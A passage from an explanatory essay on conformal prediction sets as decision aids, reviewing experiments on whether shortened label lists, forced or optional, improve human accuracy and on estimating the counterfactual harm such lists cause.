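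The 95% guarantee is also an average over all the sets of calibration photos the designer might have collected. With only 99 photos, a nominal 95% could easily be anywhere from 90% to 98%. The range narrows as the designer adds photos. The guarantee holds only if the photos resemble the cases people will face, so it lapses if a clinic buys a new camera.

Even with an accurate guarantee, a doctor given a list of psoriasis and melanoma can't tell whether melanoma has a 5% chance or a 60% chance. This matters because she might sensibly test for melanoma even if psoriasis is more likely. Hullman and colleagues argue that a reliable probability for each diagnosis would be easier to act on, although producing one takes far more data when there are many possible diagnoses. The doctor may also have learned something from the patient that the model has no access to, and the guarantee doesn't help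 her weigh that against the list.

### When a forced list helps

Some systems require the person to choose from the list. Let c be its coverage, a the person's accuracy when the right answer is on the list, and u her accuracy with the full range of answers. She is always wrong when the right answer is missing, so her accuracy with the list is c × a. The list helps if

c × a > u, or equivalently c > u / a

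Suppose a decision-maker gets 70% of cases right on her own and 85% right when choosing only from a short list that contains the answer. If the list contains the answer in 95% of cases, she gets 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%, right, so the list helps. If it contains the answer in only 80% of cases, she gets 68% right and would do better without it. To break even, the list must contain the answer in 0.70 / 0.85, or about 82%, of cases.

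Higher coverage, the share of lists that include the right answer, is not always better, because it makes lists longer. If cutting coverage from 95% to 90% shortened the lists enough to raise a decision-maker's accuracy on lists that include the right answer from 85% to 92%, she would be right 83% of the time overall, up from 81%. The designer therefore has to test different coverage levels to find the best one, which may not be 95%.

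To justify involving her, the list must also make her more accurate than the model alone, not just more accurate than she is unaided. If the model's first guess is right 85% of the time and she is right 81% of the time when choosing from the list, the clinic would get more diagnoses right by using the model's guess. If the list includes the right diagnosis 95% of the time, she would have to choose correctly in more than 0.85 / 0.95, or about 89%, of those cases to beat the model.

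Straitouri and colleagues (2022) estimated that lists from three image classifiers would raise people's accuracy from about 95% to 99%, higher than any of the classifiers alone. They calculated this from people's unaided answers, without showing anyone the lists. They assumed that when a label is removed, people choose among the remaining labels in the same proportions as before. If people shown a cat say "cat" 60% of the time, "dog" 30% and "deer" 10%, removing "dog" raises "cat" to 60/70, or 86%. Under this assumption, removing a wrong label can never lower accuracy, so only an experiment with people could show whether short lists help them.

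### Forced and optional lists

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, ran an experiment in which 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 distorted photos. There were 16 possible labels, such as bear, boat and oven. Without help, people were right 76% of the time, while the classifier's first guess was right 85% of the time.

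For each photo, the researchers showed every list that conformal prediction could produce from their classifier and calibration photos, at any coverage, so the same photo appeared with lists of different lengths. When the list contained the right label, people did better with shorter lists unless the photo was easy. This was true for both more and less accurate participants.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez had predicted this, partly from the 2015 review by Chernev and colleagues. But that review did not measure correctness, and choice overload is not needed to explain the result, since even someone guessing is right more often with a shorter list.

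They also compared two versions of the system. In the strict version, people had to choose from the list. In the lenient version, the list ended with "Other", which let them pick any of the remaining labels. People were more accurate with the strict version at every level of coverage where the system was competitive.

People with the lenient version could have given all the same answers, but they may be bad at judging when to leave the list. Suppose 1,000 lists have 95% coverage, so 50 lack the right label. If people would get 70% of those 50 right, they gain at most 35 right answers by being free to leave the list. They lose more than that if they leave just 4% of the other 950 lists, or 38, when they would otherwise have picked the right label.

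Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain their result in a similar way. With the lenient version, people chose a correct label that was missing from the list less often than they failed to choose one that was on it. This comparison overstates the benefit of restricting people to the list, because some of those failures were wrong choices from the list, which the strict version also allows. But people were more accurate with the strict version whether or not this explanation is right.

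The advantage might not extend to specialists, who may know when to distrust a list. It also depends on coverage, which is how often the list contains the right answer. If the photos change and coverage falls to 60%, people using the strict version, who must choose from the list, can get at most 60% right.

### Lists that people could ignore

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial of optional lists. The researchers randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming objects in photos shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Within each task, 50 people saw no list, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw a prediction set whose length varied. Every group could see all the labels on the screen.

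| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels to choose from | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Average length of prediction set | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Model's first guess right | 83% | 67% | 91% |
| Accuracy gain, top three over no list (d) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy gain, prediction set over no list (d) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy gain, prediction set over top three (d) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

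All these gains except the 0.3 were statistically significant. The prediction sets beat the top-three lists even though they were slightly less likely to contain the right label. The prediction sets were shorter on average, and their length showed how sure the model was, but the trial can't separate the effects of these two advantages.

People with prediction sets benefited most when the set held a single label, which amounts to the model giving one answer. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the object task with a weaker model, it produced fewer single-label sets, and people's accuracy fell much more with prediction sets than with top-three lists.

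The lists improved people's accuracy but didn't always make them more accurate than the model. In the emotions task, people with prediction sets were right 59% of the time, while the model's first guess was right 67% of the time. In the object task, people were more accurate than the model overall, but the lists tended to make them worse at recognising objects the model was bad at, such as bandages, batteries and buckets.

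People chose from the prediction sets about as often as the sets contained the right label, for example 92% of the time when coverage was 92%. This apparently well-judged trust would help only if they chose outside the set when it lacked the right label. People may have misread the coverage figure because the screen presented the average as the probability for each individual set, a mistake that Hullman and colleagues warn about.

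In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) gave people a much larger choice of 1,000 labels, with a search tool. Each of 600 participants labelled 16 photos, most distorted by blur, snow or frost. Overall accuracy was 41% with no suggestions, 63% with the model's first guess, 64% with its top ten and 66% with a prediction set. Almost all of the improvement came with the first suggestion.

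The averages hide large differences between photos. The next table covers distorted photos that were hard for the model, grouped by the length of their prediction sets.

| Suggestions | Right label shown (sets averaging 30 labels) | People right | Right label shown (sets averaging 91 labels) | People right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 24% | n/a | 52% |
| First guess | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
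| Top ten | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

In the group with the longest prediction sets, the top ten labels rarely included the right one. People who saw those ten did much worse than people with no suggestions (30% compared with 52%), even though they were free to ignore the suggestions and search for something else. A list that omits the right answer can therefore do harm even when using it is optional.

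For the same photos, a prediction set of about 91 labels nearly always included the right one, yet people did no better with it than without it. Narrowing 1,000 labels to 91 apparently helped little when people still had to read all 91. Each group contained only ten photos, so the results might be quite different with other pictures.

On undistorted hard photos, people using prediction sets were right 74% of the time when the sets averaged eight labels and 53% when they averaged about 52. The extra labels may not have caused the drop, because the model produces larger sets for photos that are hard for it to classify, and people tend to find the same photos hard.

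Zhang and colleagues also asked people what they would pay to have the same kind of suggestions in another round. On average, they said they would pay $1.70 for the first guess, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.78 for prediction sets. The suggestions had earned people about 90 cents to a dollar each in bonuses, so people overvalued all three kinds. They also showed no sign of recognising which kind had helped most, much like the people who chose among lotteries in rounds.

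### Choosing one action after another

Many decisions have no single right answer, and each one changes what the person faces next. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) studied such decisions in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, using a game in which 1,600 people fought a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread at random to some of the tiles next to those still burning.

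An AI agent rated every burning tile on a scale from 0 for the worst choice to 1 for the best. Players could select only tiles rated within a certain distance of the best, apart from a small random adjustment. At a distance of 0.1, for example, they could select a tile rated 0.93 but not one rated 0.85. Players had almost no choice at a distance of 0 and could select any burning tile at a distance of 1.

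At the best distance, around 0.1, players with a narrowed choice scored 29.65% better than players with a free choice and 2.31% better than the AI agent alone. The score falls by about a point for each tile that catches fire, so players with a narrowed choice lost roughly 30% fewer tiles than those with a free choice.

About 94% of that improvement came from the agent, since the two percentages imply that the agent playing alone would have lost about 28% fewer tiles than unaided people. The distances tested ranged from nearly full control by the agent to full control by the player, so the best one was bound to do at least about as well as either alone. The 2.31% gain over the agent may be slightly inflated because it comes from the best of dozens of distances. But several distances beat the agent, so people probably added something.

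In a toy game with a simulated fire, researchers can try every distance hundreds of times, which a fire service cannot do. Real decisions also produce incomplete data. A doctor who prescribes one drug never learns how the patient would have done on another, whereas the correct label for a photo of a dog stays the same whatever label people choose. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) develops a theory of prediction sets for decisions in which the outcome depends on the action taken.

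### People who would have been right alone

A list can raise average accuracy and still lead some people to a wrong answer when they would have been right without it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm and show how to estimate it when people must choose from the list, in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*.

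The same person can't answer a question for the first time both with the full range of options and with a shortened list, so estimating the harm from shortened lists requires an assumption. The simplest is that anyone who would find the right answer in the full range would also find it in a shorter list that contains it. The people harmed are then those who would have chosen correctly from the full range but whose list omits the right answer.

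In the earlier example, a person gets 700 of 1,000 cases right alone and about 808 with the list. The list omits the right answer in 50 cases. If she would have gotten 70% of those right alone, she loses 35 right answers by using the list and gains about 143 others. She loses fewer if the model mostly fails on cases that people also find hard.

A weaker assumption is that a shorter list containing the right answer does not reduce the share of people who find it. Experiments can test this, and the 2023 results support it. Under this assumption, some people could still switch from right to wrong, as long as at least as many switch from wrong to right. In the example, the list contains the right answer in 285 of the cases she gets wrong alone, so up to 285 more people could be harmed, for a total of up to 320. A range of 35 to 320 is too wide to be much use, and Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge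 that the gap is often large.

A designer who accepts the simpler assumption can limit the harm before anyone uses the system, because the estimate requires only people's unaided answers. If h of n calibration cases would be harmful, the rule is to accept a setting only when

(h + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

With 99 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, the designer can accept up to four harmful cases.

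Straitouri and colleagues applied this method to the photos with 16 labels, using unaided answers from 145 people and the data from the 2023 experiment. Every system that narrowed the choice caused some harm. With five classifiers, the most accurate settings exceeded a harm limit of 1%, so a designer who kept to that limit would have to accept more errors overall.

Whether to accept that trade-off depends on how much harm the errors do. The method counts every wrong answer equally, but a missed melanoma is worse than a missed case of eczema. The harm could also fall mainly on one group, such as patients whose skin colour is rare in the training data.

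### Information or fewer options

A short list from a good model indicates which answers are likely and leaves a person with fewer to consider. Only the second benefit would count as relief from choice overload. Most of these experiments were not designed to separate the two benefits, but some come close.

Cresswell and colleagues showed every group all the labels, so the gains in their trial came from information. In the comparison between strict and lenient lists, people saw the same labels except for "Other". The strict version was better because it stopped people from choosing labels outside the list, not because it showed less on the screen.

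Information alone could also explain large gains from a forced list. In the example, accuracy rises from 70% to 85% when the list contains the right answer. Of every 100 unaided answers, 30 are wrong. If the list removes the labels that attracted about 18 of those 30, and people otherwise choose in the same proportions, accuracy rises to 85%. This would happen even if people found choosing no easier and looked at the photo no more carefully.

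This gives researchers a benchmark. If people do better on short lists than these proportions predict, fewer options may have helped them think. But they could also beat the benchmark by using the list as a clue, so a better test would keep the information the same. For example, a researcher could use lists of three labels that always contain the right answer, and tell everyone so. One group would see only those three, while another would see all 20, with the three highlighted and the other 17 impossible to select. Both groups would have the same information and the same possible answers, so any difference in accuracy or time would come from the number of labels on the screen. Adding a third group that sees 20 unmarked labels would show how much the information helps.

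The fire game used only the highlighted version, in which tiles that players could not select were faded but still visible. Hiding those tiles would have made the comparison unfair, because players needed to see where the fire was.

Whether a list saves people effort also depends on how they use it. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, about 39% of people with prediction sets said they looked at the suggestions first and then judged them, while about 23% said they formed their own view and then checked whether it was on the list. A list can't save much work for people who have already made up their minds when they read it. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, prediction sets made people reliably faster only in the names task. In the emotions task, the group without a list was the fastest on average.
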